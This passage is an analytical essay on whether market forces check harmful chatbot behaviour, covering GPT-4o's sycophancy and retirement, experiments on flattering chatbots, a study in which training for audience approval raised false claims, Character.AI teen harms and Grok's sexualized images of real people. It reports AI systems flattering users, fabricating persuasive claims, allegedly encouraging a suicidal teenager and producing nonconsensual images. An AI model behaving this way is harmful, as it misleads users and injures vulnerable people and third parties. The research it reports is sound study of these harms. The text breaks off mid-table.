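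In his memo, Altman told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that he wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, he also postponed advertising, so he was willing to give up some early revenue for a better product.

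His chosen method was "better use of user signals". *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of the *Wall Street Journal* article by Schechner and his colleagues, explains what those signals are. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT shows some users two answers side by side and asks which they prefer. OpenAI turns the choices into a signal for post-training, a method staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

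LM Arena works in much the same way. Visitors put a question to two models and pick the answer they prefer, which raises or lowers each model's rank. Training on users' choices is therefore close to practicing for the leaderboard. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on such choices barely improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but one that the company entered anonymously on LM Arena did far better than expected. The method also produced what a person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump" in daily users.

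Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. The *Journal*'s reporters link the method directly to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Altman nonetheless wrote in his memo that OpenAI should, for example, be at the top of LM Arena. Google's lead thus put pressure on OpenAI to win a contest in which users choose what they like, and the quickest way to win is to train on those preferences.

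The memo also called for more personalization, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations and mirror their tone. Some doctors and advocates for victims suspect this feature worsened users' mental health problems. Because of competition, executives also overruled employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, to improve it.

OpenAI told the *Journal* that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and testing, so it can make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". It said it had also adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. According to the article, Altman believed the company had contained the method's worst effects and could now get its benefits.

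### Warmer models and stricter guardrails

OpenAI first changed GPT-5's manner about a week after the launch, announcing that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier" after complaints that it felt too formal. OpenAI said users would notice touches such as "Good question" or "Great start", which it distinguished from flattery, and that internal tests had shown "no rise in sycophancy". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the announcement, which gave no figures. The developer who began the thread complained that "Great question!" was appearing in responses where it had not appeared before.

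By autumn customers could choose a personality such as candid, quirky or friendly. Later they could also adjust the model's warmth, enthusiasm and use of emoji. OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The company was tightening its rules for troubled users over the same months. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list these changes alongside the adjustments to tone:

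| Date | Model or document | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better recognition of distress; more referrals to real-world help |
| October 27, 2025 | Model Spec | Guidance against reinforcing delusions or encouraging emotional reliance |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational default personality |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More "measured and grounded" tone |
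| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural everyday conversation |
| August 18, 2026 | Model Spec | Clearer guidance on users' false or unsupported premises |

Not all of these changes suggest an effort to please people. Teasers at the end of an answer invite another message, so a company interested only in longer conversations would have kept them. The guidance on false premises addresses sycophancy directly, although the April update had shown that a model can break the Model Spec's rules.

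Some people who had campaigned for GPT-4o resented the new guardrails. From October, ChatGPT sent sensitive parts of a conversation to GPT-5 Instant even if the user had picked another non-reasoning model, such as GPT-4o. Subscribers who had regained access to GPT-4o could therefore get replies from a different model when they were upset. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports similar dislike of GPT-5.2, whose safeguards look for possible health concerns and discourage the close relationships that some people had formed with GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledged part of the complaint and promised to fix "overly cautious or preachy responses".

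### The retirement of February 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. This gave users 15 days' warning, though Altman had pledged "plenty of notice." The company explained that newer models offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Users protested again. During a live podcast with Altman on February 6, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. This time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

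The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted the model in August. By January, users had to pay for it and select it themselves, and six months of updates had given them reasons to switch to other models. If the figure refers to all users, it also includes the great majority, whose free accounts did not let them choose GPT-4o. If about 8.5% of users pay, as OpenAI later told investors, then 0.1% of all users is about 1.2% of those who could choose it.

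GPT-4o's appeal had extended well beyond its most devoted users. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of models, had people compare it with GPT-5. They preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time, with the rest tied. The company called GPT-4o a "sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 a "polite professional". A commercial test like this deserves some caution, but the nearly even split suggests that many people who never posted a complaint would have found GPT-4o at least as pleasant as GPT-5.

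Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% of users meant about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number may have been several times larger, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. At $20 a month, 100,000 subscribers would pay $24 million a year. That would sustain a small company, but it is less than a thousandth of the roughly $50 billion a year that OpenAI was earning later in 2026, and OpenAI must weigh it against the cost of running an extra model.

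The same arithmetic explains how a small group can dominate a public argument. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August, so the 10,000 upvotes on that angry Reddit post represented at most one user in 70,000. People who feel they have lost a friend will post every day for weeks, while those who find GPT-5 slightly better have no reason to post, so an executive reading the forum sees only the first group.

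OpenAI could see the usage figures as well as the forum, and Altman had said from the start that usage would decide how long GPT-4o stayed. Once most of its users had moved to newer models, the remaining ones could threaten little revenue, however loudly they complained. Lawsuits may also have mattered, though OpenAI's announcement did not mention them. Bereaved families had accused the company of putting engagement ahead of safety with GPT-4o.

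Some of the remaining users tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirmed that the model was still on sale there, so these users could give up ChatGPT and remain OpenAI's customers.

### Warmth and false agreement

On one reading of these events, competition pushed OpenAI back toward the sycophancy it had spent the summer correcting. Customers objected to the less sycophantic model, and the company restored the old one for those who paid. Then its executives worried about rivals and called for more of the training that had helped cause the problem. A commenter in a thread by Newgas on the LessWrong forum compared OpenAI to a cigarette company that stops supplying its addicts and then gives in.

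The other reading is that users were asking for a warm tone, which an assistant can have without agreeing falsely. If someone plans to put her savings into a café that serves soggy cereal, an idea that the April update said "has potential", a warm assistant can say that it sees how much the plan means to her and that she would probably lose the money. A cold assistant can still be sycophantic by replying, "The plan is sound. Proceed." On this view, OpenAI's customers had a reasonable complaint about GPT-5's manner, and the company responded with friendlier models and selectable tones while keeping most of the honesty.

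"Good question" falls somewhere between politeness and sycophancy. Futurism pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how praising what users write differs from sycophancy. Between people the phrase is often just a courtesy, but it also expresses a judgment, and a model that says it to everyone will say it about bad questions. One test is to give a model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. The model is being polite if only its tone changes, and sycophantic if it rates the plan higher when it belongs to the user.

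People can come to depend on a chatbot even if it never tells them anything false, so separating tone from content does not remove every concern about GPT-4o. OpenAI's analysis after GPT-5's release found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users, which would be about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million users. Warmth presumably contributes to this attachment, so a provider could offer it without false agreement and still leave some customers worse off.

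The restoration of GPT-4o is hard to reconcile with the charitable reading. OpenAI had measured the model as almost three times as sycophantic as its replacement, yet sold it, with both its warmth and its flattery, for another six months. It could have offered only the friendlier GPT-5 that it released within days anyway. In its defense, people had lost a work tool without warning, and a transition period was a fair remedy.

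The two outside studies from 2026 described earlier give a mixed answer on whether false agreement rose as later models became warmer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found lower sycophancy in GPT-5, which suggests that some of the August correction lasted. GPT-6 Astra failed more than a quarter of the flattery cases in *FIGS*, but this does not show that the models have become worse. That result cannot be compared with OpenAI's score for GPT-4o because the two tests use different conversations and standards.

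The *FIGS* result casts doubt on the claim that OpenAI has learned to supply warmth without false agreement. The instruction that curbed Astra's flattery also made it colder to users who deserved support. OpenAI's training methods are less crude than a single instruction and might do better. As released, though, Astra was rarely cold and often sycophantic, which is what a company would expect to get by listening to the complaints of August 2025.

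## Experiments on whether people reward flattering or deceptive models

The protests over GPT-4o do not show whether ChatGPT's users wanted agreement or only warmth, because OpenAI changed the model's tone, abilities and honesty at once. Researchers can separate these factors in experiments, where they give randomly chosen people chatbots that differ in how readily they agree, then ask which ones people trust and would use again.

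### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Most earlier tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would accept a false claim, such as "Nice is the capital of France." Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether models endorse what their users have done. For example, if a user says they think they did something wrong and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the model has flattered the user even though it disagreed with what they said.

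Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version under the same title in *Science*, with one more experiment and slightly revised figures. They gave three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash:

- On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The paper puts the models' rate 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points, which would make it about 87%.
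- On 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault, the models cleared the poster 51% of the time. The researchers had picked only posts whose authors the forum had found at fault.
- On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

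The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors to such a park should take their trash home. GPT-4o's response called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of cans unfortunate.

The 51% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers made the models answer the Reddit posts with a bare verdict, at fault or not, and random guessing would have cleared half the posters. The score shows that models often miss a fault that people see, but it doesn't show on its own that they favor the user. The advice requests are better evidence of that, since human advisers had answered the same requests. The rate for those requests covers only replies that plainly endorsed or rejected the action, a median of 885 per model, but the researchers found the same pattern when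 they counted the vaguer replies in other ways.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants to test how endorsement affects people. In two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or, like the forum, told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. For some participants, the researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and for others, as the opposite.

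People who discussed their own conflict with the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to apologize, put things right or change their behavior. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels, where feeling right rose by 43% and 62% and willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

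Participants still rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the agreeable chatbot 6% to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. They described the agreeable chatbot with words like "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one, which suggests that many did not recognize the flattery.

One of the experiments also varied the tone. Some participants read a reply written in the voice of a close friend, while others read the same content in a neutral, machine-like style. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt, how good they thought the reply was or whether they would return, whereas agreement affected all three. This counts against the more charitable explanation of the GPT-4o protest, that customers wanted warmth and the flattery was incidental. But a single reply is a poor test of warmth,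 since many of the people who mourned GPT-4o had used it for months.

The critical chatbot in the live experiment was unusually harsh. It condemned whatever the user had done, even in conflicts where the user may have behaved well, so some participants may have rejected it for being unfair rather than candid. This objection is weaker for the imagined quarrels, where people preferred the agreeable reply even though the critical one matched the forum's verdict. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison because people often took neutral replies as approval.

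Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce these harms, and they propose that regulators require audits of a model's behavior before release. Their results suggest that users won't punish an assistant for taking their side, but don't show whether users would reward a company for making its assistant even more flattering.

### How much flattery users want

John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University tested that in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten of 30 decisions that economists commonly study. Participants chose, for example, how to divide money between a savings account and the stock market, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or what tax a household owed. Most of the decisions affected their pay.

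Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. In half of the conversations, the chatbot had an ordinary, friendly manner. In the other half, it had the same instructions plus one to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, again at random, and participants did not know which version they had.

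Even the ordinary chatbot favored its user, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the person's initial leaning. The extra instruction increased that to 77%. Yet talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning. Participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart if they decided alone, but about 0.81 apart, a fifth less, if they talked to the ordinary chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

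Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that a biased adviser can still be informative. More than a third of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning, and people tend to overlook those. On tasks with a correct answer, participants made smaller errors after talking to it. A customer who stays with a mildly flattering assistant may therefore be making a sensible choice.

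With the more flattering chatbot, most of this benefit disappeared, and the gap between the two groups was almost as wide as if nobody had consulted a chatbot. Yet on a five-point scale, users rated it only 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation, about 65% overall said yes, and the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more flattering version. That difference is statistically weak, significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%. The more flattering chatbot also left people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did.

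These differences are in the direction that market discipline requires, but a provider would have little reason to act on them. Participants responded much more strongly to the underlying model. The share who chose the same model again was over 5 percentage points higher for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4o. A company that wanted to keep these users would gain far more from releasing a better model than from making the current one less flattering. The preference for GPT-5.2 also contrasts with the loyalty of GPT-4o's devotees, though participants spent only three minutes on a savings decision, which was too short for them to become attached to a model.

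Conlon and Schwardmann then checked whether their ordinary chatbot was typical. They sent the same 60 opening messages, two for each decision, to 54 other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI. A rating model counted the considerations on each side in each reply. All 54 models favored the user's side, but about 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the more flattering version.

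The models' measured sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but the rise is too small to distinguish from chance. At that rate, they would take about ten years to reach the level of the more flattering chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann find this reassuring, because companies could sell more sycophantic models and have not done so. But sycophancy did not visibly fall across the industry after the public mockery of April 2025. The test covers only first replies about economic decisions, so it could have missed improvements elsewhere, such as in how models handle delusions.

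### Why both results can be right

Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the more flattering chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann found a slight preference against it. Differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Less flattering chatbot | Tells users they were wrong | Ordinary manner, mildly biased toward the user |
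| More flattering chatbot | Endorses users about as often as commercial models | More biased than any of the 54 models tested |
| Subject | Personal quarrels | Mostly economic decisions |
| Measure of demand | Stated likelihood of returning | Choice of chatbot for a later conversation |
| Result for the more flattering chatbot | 13% higher | 1.5 percentage points lower |

In both experiments, people preferred the chatbot most like those already on sale. They liked a typical amount of agreement better than condemnation, and slightly better than more agreement than usual. Both results could arise if people's liking for flattery increases with the amount up to a point and then falls. The experiments are only roughly comparable, because one team counted endorsements of the user's actions and the other counted arguments for each side of a decision.

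Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best. If so, competition discourages companies from making their models either much more sycophantic or much more candid, because both changes would annoy users. Competition would then hold the harm from sycophancy steady rather than remove it, since even the typical level makes people less willing to apologize after a quarrel.

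Criticism is harder to accept on some subjects than on others. People who learn that they misjudged a tax bill can correct the figure and collect a bonus without having to think less of themselves, as they would if they learned that they had treated a sister badly. Conlon and Schwardmann's list included moral decisions, such as how much to give away, and the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first leaning on those as well, but none required participants to defend something they had already done to another person. The two economists accept that flattery may do more damage where a person's identity or self-regard is involved.

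Neither study measured demand in a way that closely resembles cancelling a subscription. Cheng and colleagues asked people to predict their own behavior, with nothing at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann asked for a choice with consequences, but they carried it out for only 1% of participants, and the reward was one more short chat with a preferred chatbot. Participants in both studies used chatbots that the researchers supplied for free, for at most about an hour. OpenAI's A/B tests measured use of a real product, and people returned more often to a flattering candidate for the April 2025 update. This result gives some support to Cheng and colleagues, though that candidate may have differed in other ways from the versions it was tested against.

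### Users who notice

Participants did not know that the researchers had made some chatbots more flattering than others, but people who use an assistant every day sometimes notice when it flatters them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how users detect sycophancy and how they respond. The three researchers searched Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts from July to December 2025, with about 140,000 comments, from roughly 54,000 users.

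The easiest sign to spot was stock praise, such as an answer that opens by calling the question "beautiful". Other users tested the model deliberately. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup gave it weak business ideas, and it approved all of them. Some pretended to be a different person, reworded a question to see whether the answer flipped, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had praised them. These checks take effort, and most work only for someone who already suspects a problem or knows the right answer, whereas a person asking about a quarrel with a sister has no right answer to check against.

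Many users who noticed the flattery tried to fix it themselves. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions or prompts for making ChatGPT less agreeable. Users told it to challenge their reasoning or act as a stern critic, or phrased questions to hide the answer they hoped for. Others learned to skip the compliments. Some stopped discussing personal matters with AI, and some switched to a rival. Three quotations under a single user number describe testing ChatGPT with bad ideas, successfully instructing it to push back, and switching to Grok, which had called an offensive joke rude.

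Users who work around a model's flattery put less pressure on the provider to fix it. They have not left (Hirschman's "exit"), and if the workaround succeeds, they may have nothing to complain about (his "voice"). The model still flatters by default the people who never noticed, and they need the correction most. Noshin and colleagues do not report how many people switched, so their study shows that some users leave over sycophancy, but not that enough leave to affect a company.

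Not everyone who noticed the behavior objected to it. The researchers estimated that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about it and 9.5% expressed negative ones. Some users credited ChatGPT's validation with helping them through trauma, isolation or an abusive relationship, and one mental health practitioner defended GPT-4o's affirmations as healing. Others reported a kind of addiction, or said they lost all motivation for a project once they realized the praise had been empty.

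These percentages are rough. They come from counting emotional words, a method that handles sarcasm badly. The sample came from a search for sycophancy, so it cannot show what share of ChatGPT's users ever notice the problem. It also covers the months when GPT-4o's supporters were campaigning on Reddit, which probably inflated the positive share. Still, even in a group selected for talking about flattery, a company would have heard about as much praise as complaint.

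### Training a model to win over an audience

Flattery affects a provider's own customers, but when a customer such as a shop uses a language model to write advertisements, the model might deceive people who are not the provider's customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens to a model's honesty when training rewards it for winning such people over. (This is James Zou, not the Jennifer Zou who surveyed users of AI assistants.)

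The experiments used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and the same number for testing. The models were instructed to stay truthful.

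For each text, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different life story, read both, wrote down their thoughts and picked one. The researchers kept the message that the majority preferred and trained the model to produce more like it. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts, so that it could learn why a message had won. Afterward, the trained model competed against its original version for the audience's votes, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content.

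The table gives the results for text feedback. An even contest would be 50%.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
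| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description had not mentioned silicone. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, it reported 80 deaths where the article had reported at least 78. Training also made campaign statements more populist. One original statement presented the candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while the trained model's version described him as fighting an assault on it by the "radical progressive left".

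The paper's summary reports these changes as relative increases, which makes some of them sound larger than they are. Deceptive marketing by Llama rose 14%, from about 23 to 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024, but repeated checks of the original model's pitches varied by more than that. For sales and elections, the summary also pairs a gain in votes from one trained model with a rise in deception from another. The social media result for Qwen is much firmer. False posts rose 189%, from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, in the same model that made the largest gain with its audience.

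Training made Llama's social media posts more popular and more accurate, but it made Qwen's sales pitches more misleading with hardly any gain in sales. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of life stories. On average, training increased this audience's approval at least as much. Misleading sales claims and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly. Competition for approval can make a model less honest, but how much depends on the model, the task and the audience's tastes.

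In one test, real people compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate among simulated shoppers. This is good evidence that the model's persuasive skill carried over to real people. But the test measured the descriptions' overall appeal, so it does not show whether people were drawn to the false claims or to better writing.

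Simulated audiences also lack most of the ways real ones can punish a dishonest seller. GPT-4o-mini chose between two pitches and never received the product. A real buyer who pays for a silicone watch case and receives a plastic one can return it, write a bad review, avoid the shop or complain to a regulator. Voters can look up a claim or hear an opponent rebut it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabricated information, which would weaken the effect. The simulation best represents markets where people decide quickly and seldom learn the truth, so it fits social media better than electronics.

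Even when buyers punish deception, the seller bears the loss first. The company that supplied the model loses money only if the seller traces the returned watch cases to the AI's writing and changes providers. Until then, a model that wins more sales is a better product for the seller. Providers can restrict such uses by policy. OpenAI blocked El and Zou from training GPT-4o-mini on the election task through its service, but they found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

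## Character.AI's companions and Grok's image tool

In two of the most serious cases so far, the pressure for a correction did not come from customers. Teenagers valued Character.AI's chatbots as intimate companions, but several families say the chatbots contributed to their children's deaths or injuries. Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turned photographs of real people into sexualized images because users asked it to, and the people harmed were those in the pictures, not the users.

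### Teenagers and their companions

Character.AI sells conversation with invented characters. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, explains in its guide to the service that anyone can create one. The company markets the service as "AI that feels alive". According to a court order quoted in Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*, the characters imitated human speech, stuttering to convey nervousness and making sounds such as "Uhm" and "Heh". The lawsuit alleges that the app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

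In *Google Settles With Families Who Say It Killed Their Teen Children*, Wilkins describes Character.AI as explosively popular with teenagers, who made up a huge portion of its users, and as barely moderated, with chatbots modeled on school shooters and eating disorder coaches. When the company later began phasing out young people's conversations with its chatbots, it first capped them at two hours a day, which suggests that more than a few had been spending longer than that.

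The best-known case is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando. He downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and mainly talked to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. His parents hired a therapist for his mental health, but he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports her allegations that his relationship with the chatbots had caused him to withdraw from his family and that the platform had not responded adequately when he wrote about harming himself. According to court documents, he was messaging a chatbot in the moments before his death, and it encouraged him to "come home" to it.

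The claims never went to trial, so no court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death. The case still illustrates why market pressure is a weak check on companion chatbots. A teenager attached to a companion doesn't want to leave it, much as some adults didn't want to lose GPT-4o. Parents have far more reason to object, but they are not the users. Garcia learned only after her son's death that his last conversation had been with a chatbot.

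### Why Character.AI shut minors out

Other families sued after Garcia, alleging that the chatbots had worsened teenagers' mental health and exposed them to sexually explicit material. Character.AI and other defendants argued that the U.S. First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a chatbot's output. In 2025 Judge Anne C. Conway declined to dismiss Garcia's case on that ground, so the company faced a possible trial.

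On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day at first and then lower the limit. According to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*, the company attributed the change to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. It did not mention demand from teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that the announcement followed a growing number of lawsuits by families.

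Character.AI turned young customers away, so it cannot have acted for fear of losing them. It may have hoped to reassure adult users or investors, but the legal explanation fits the dates better. The company acted about 20 months after Setzer's death and a year after the first suit. By then a judge had let that suit proceed and others had followed, but no court had ordered the change. Lawsuits can alter a company's conduct well before a verdict, because a trial brings expense, the risk of damages and the disclosure of internal documents. Wilkins thinks Character.AI and Google probably feared such disclosure when they settled.

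On January 7, 2026, Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google settled Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas on undisclosed terms. By January 13, the law firm that had brought the cases said it had settled all its claims against these defendants over harm to children. The firm credited Character.AI with "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety over the past year. The agreement avoided a trial but left open whether chatbot output counts as protected speech and when a company is liable for it.

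Google was the business partner with the most influence over Character.AI, so its conduct is a fair test of whether partners punish misbehavior that users tolerate. In the summer of 2024, after Setzer's death but before the lawsuit made it widely known, Google agreed to license Character.AI's technology. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* reports that the deal was worth $2.7 billion and that Google rehired both founders. Google may have asked about teenagers' safety in private, but the deal as reported rewarded Character.AI. The deal also connected Google to the families' lawsuits, which gave Google a financial reason to care about the chatbots' conduct that the deal itself apparently had not.

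There is little public evidence about where the teenagers went. Some probably stayed, since any age check makes mistakes. Character.AI built a tool that estimates age from a user's conversations and hired an outside company to check identity documents. The teenagers it excluded had other chatbots to turn to. Duffy cites a Pew Research Center survey from December 2025 in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they used chatbots daily. Character.AI clearly still wanted its young users' attention, since it offered them videos, stories and streams featuring its characters.

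If many of the excluded teenagers moved to a less careful companion app, Character.AI lost business to a rival because of its correction, and the teenagers were still at risk. A company that expects this has a reason to wait until its rivals face the same rule or the same lawsuits. In a statement, the families' law firm encouraged other technology companies to adopt similar standards, which would protect more teenagers and help Character.AI lose less business for having acted first.

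### Strangers' photographs on X

Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owned at the time. Users can address the account in a post and get a public reply. On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs, according to a news report republished by Newswav. People soon used it to remove the clothes from pictures of real women and children or to put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

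Interest in Grok's image tool rose sharply on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted, and reported the results for *The New York Times* in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many.

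Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexualized. The *Times* reporters ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through one AI model to detect women and another to judge whether the picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the center classified 12,995 of them as sexualized, which corresponds to about 3 million out of some 4.6 million.

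The center's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. Its definition is also broad, covering any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear. Neither count directly measures consent, so some of the pictures may show people who wanted them or people who do not exist. The center is also in a legal dispute with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over earlier research. A judge dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January. But the newspaper's separate, deliberately conservative count is also in the millions.

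The center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, assuming the center classified the images correctly. Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. His statement does not directly contradict the center's findings, because the center also counted images of children in revealing clothing.

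All these counts cover only what Grok posted on X and exclude images people made privately in the Grok app or on its website.

Exit, in Hirschman's sense, was of little use to the victims. Some were well-known performers and others were ordinary X users who could have deleted their accounts, but anyone with a copy of their photograph could still have given it to Grok. Leaving would also have made it harder to see what others were posting about them. They could complain, and one woman wrote on January 5, "Immediately delete this," but threatening to take her business elsewhere would not have protected her.

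Grok's customers and its victims were also largely different people. Computer Weekly describes an earlier sample of Grok's images in which 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. According to Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X*, 82% of the Grok app's American users were male in February 2026, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. The app's audience differs from X's, but the contrast suggests that few of Grok's most regular users had reason to fear that someone would use Grok on their own pictures.

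### Growth during the scandal

On January 6, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images. AIgazine, using figures from the analytics firm Similarweb, estimates that Grok's monthly users rose from about 47 million in December to just over 60 million in January. According to Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month*, Grok entered the ten most downloaded apps on Apple's App Store for the first time that month, with estimated downloads of about 7 million.

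The scandal did not cause all of this growth. January was Grok's fourth month of growth in a row, according to Similarweb, and the app has many uses besides editing photographs. Grok might also have grown even faster without the bad publicity. But if many customers left in disgust, more new customers joined than left.

Apptopia estimates that the share of X's American users who stop using it each quarter rose from 14% in early 2024 to 20% in early 2026. The share increased every quarter over that period, so the images did not start the trend. X's daily use in the United States still reached a two-year high in the first quarter of 2026.

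Downloads of the Grok app later fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic estimates in a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Social Media Today. (Such estimates are rough; Similarweb put the January figure at 16 million.) A defender of market discipline might see the drop as delayed punishment, while Social Media Today attributes it to X limiting some of Grok's functions to paying users. On that account, the company lost potential customers partly because it had restricted a popular form of abuse. The evidence is not enough to decide between these explanations, since xAI also lost several top engineers that spring and Musk admitted that the company "was not built right first time around".

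### What moved xAI

The restrictions came in stages, and their order says a good deal about their causes.

| Date | Outside pressure | Response of Musk, X or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| By January 5 | French ministers complain to prosecutors; India, the European Commission and the British regulator Ofcom demand explanations | Musk answers public figures' concerns with laughing emojis |
| January 6 | | X announces record engagement |
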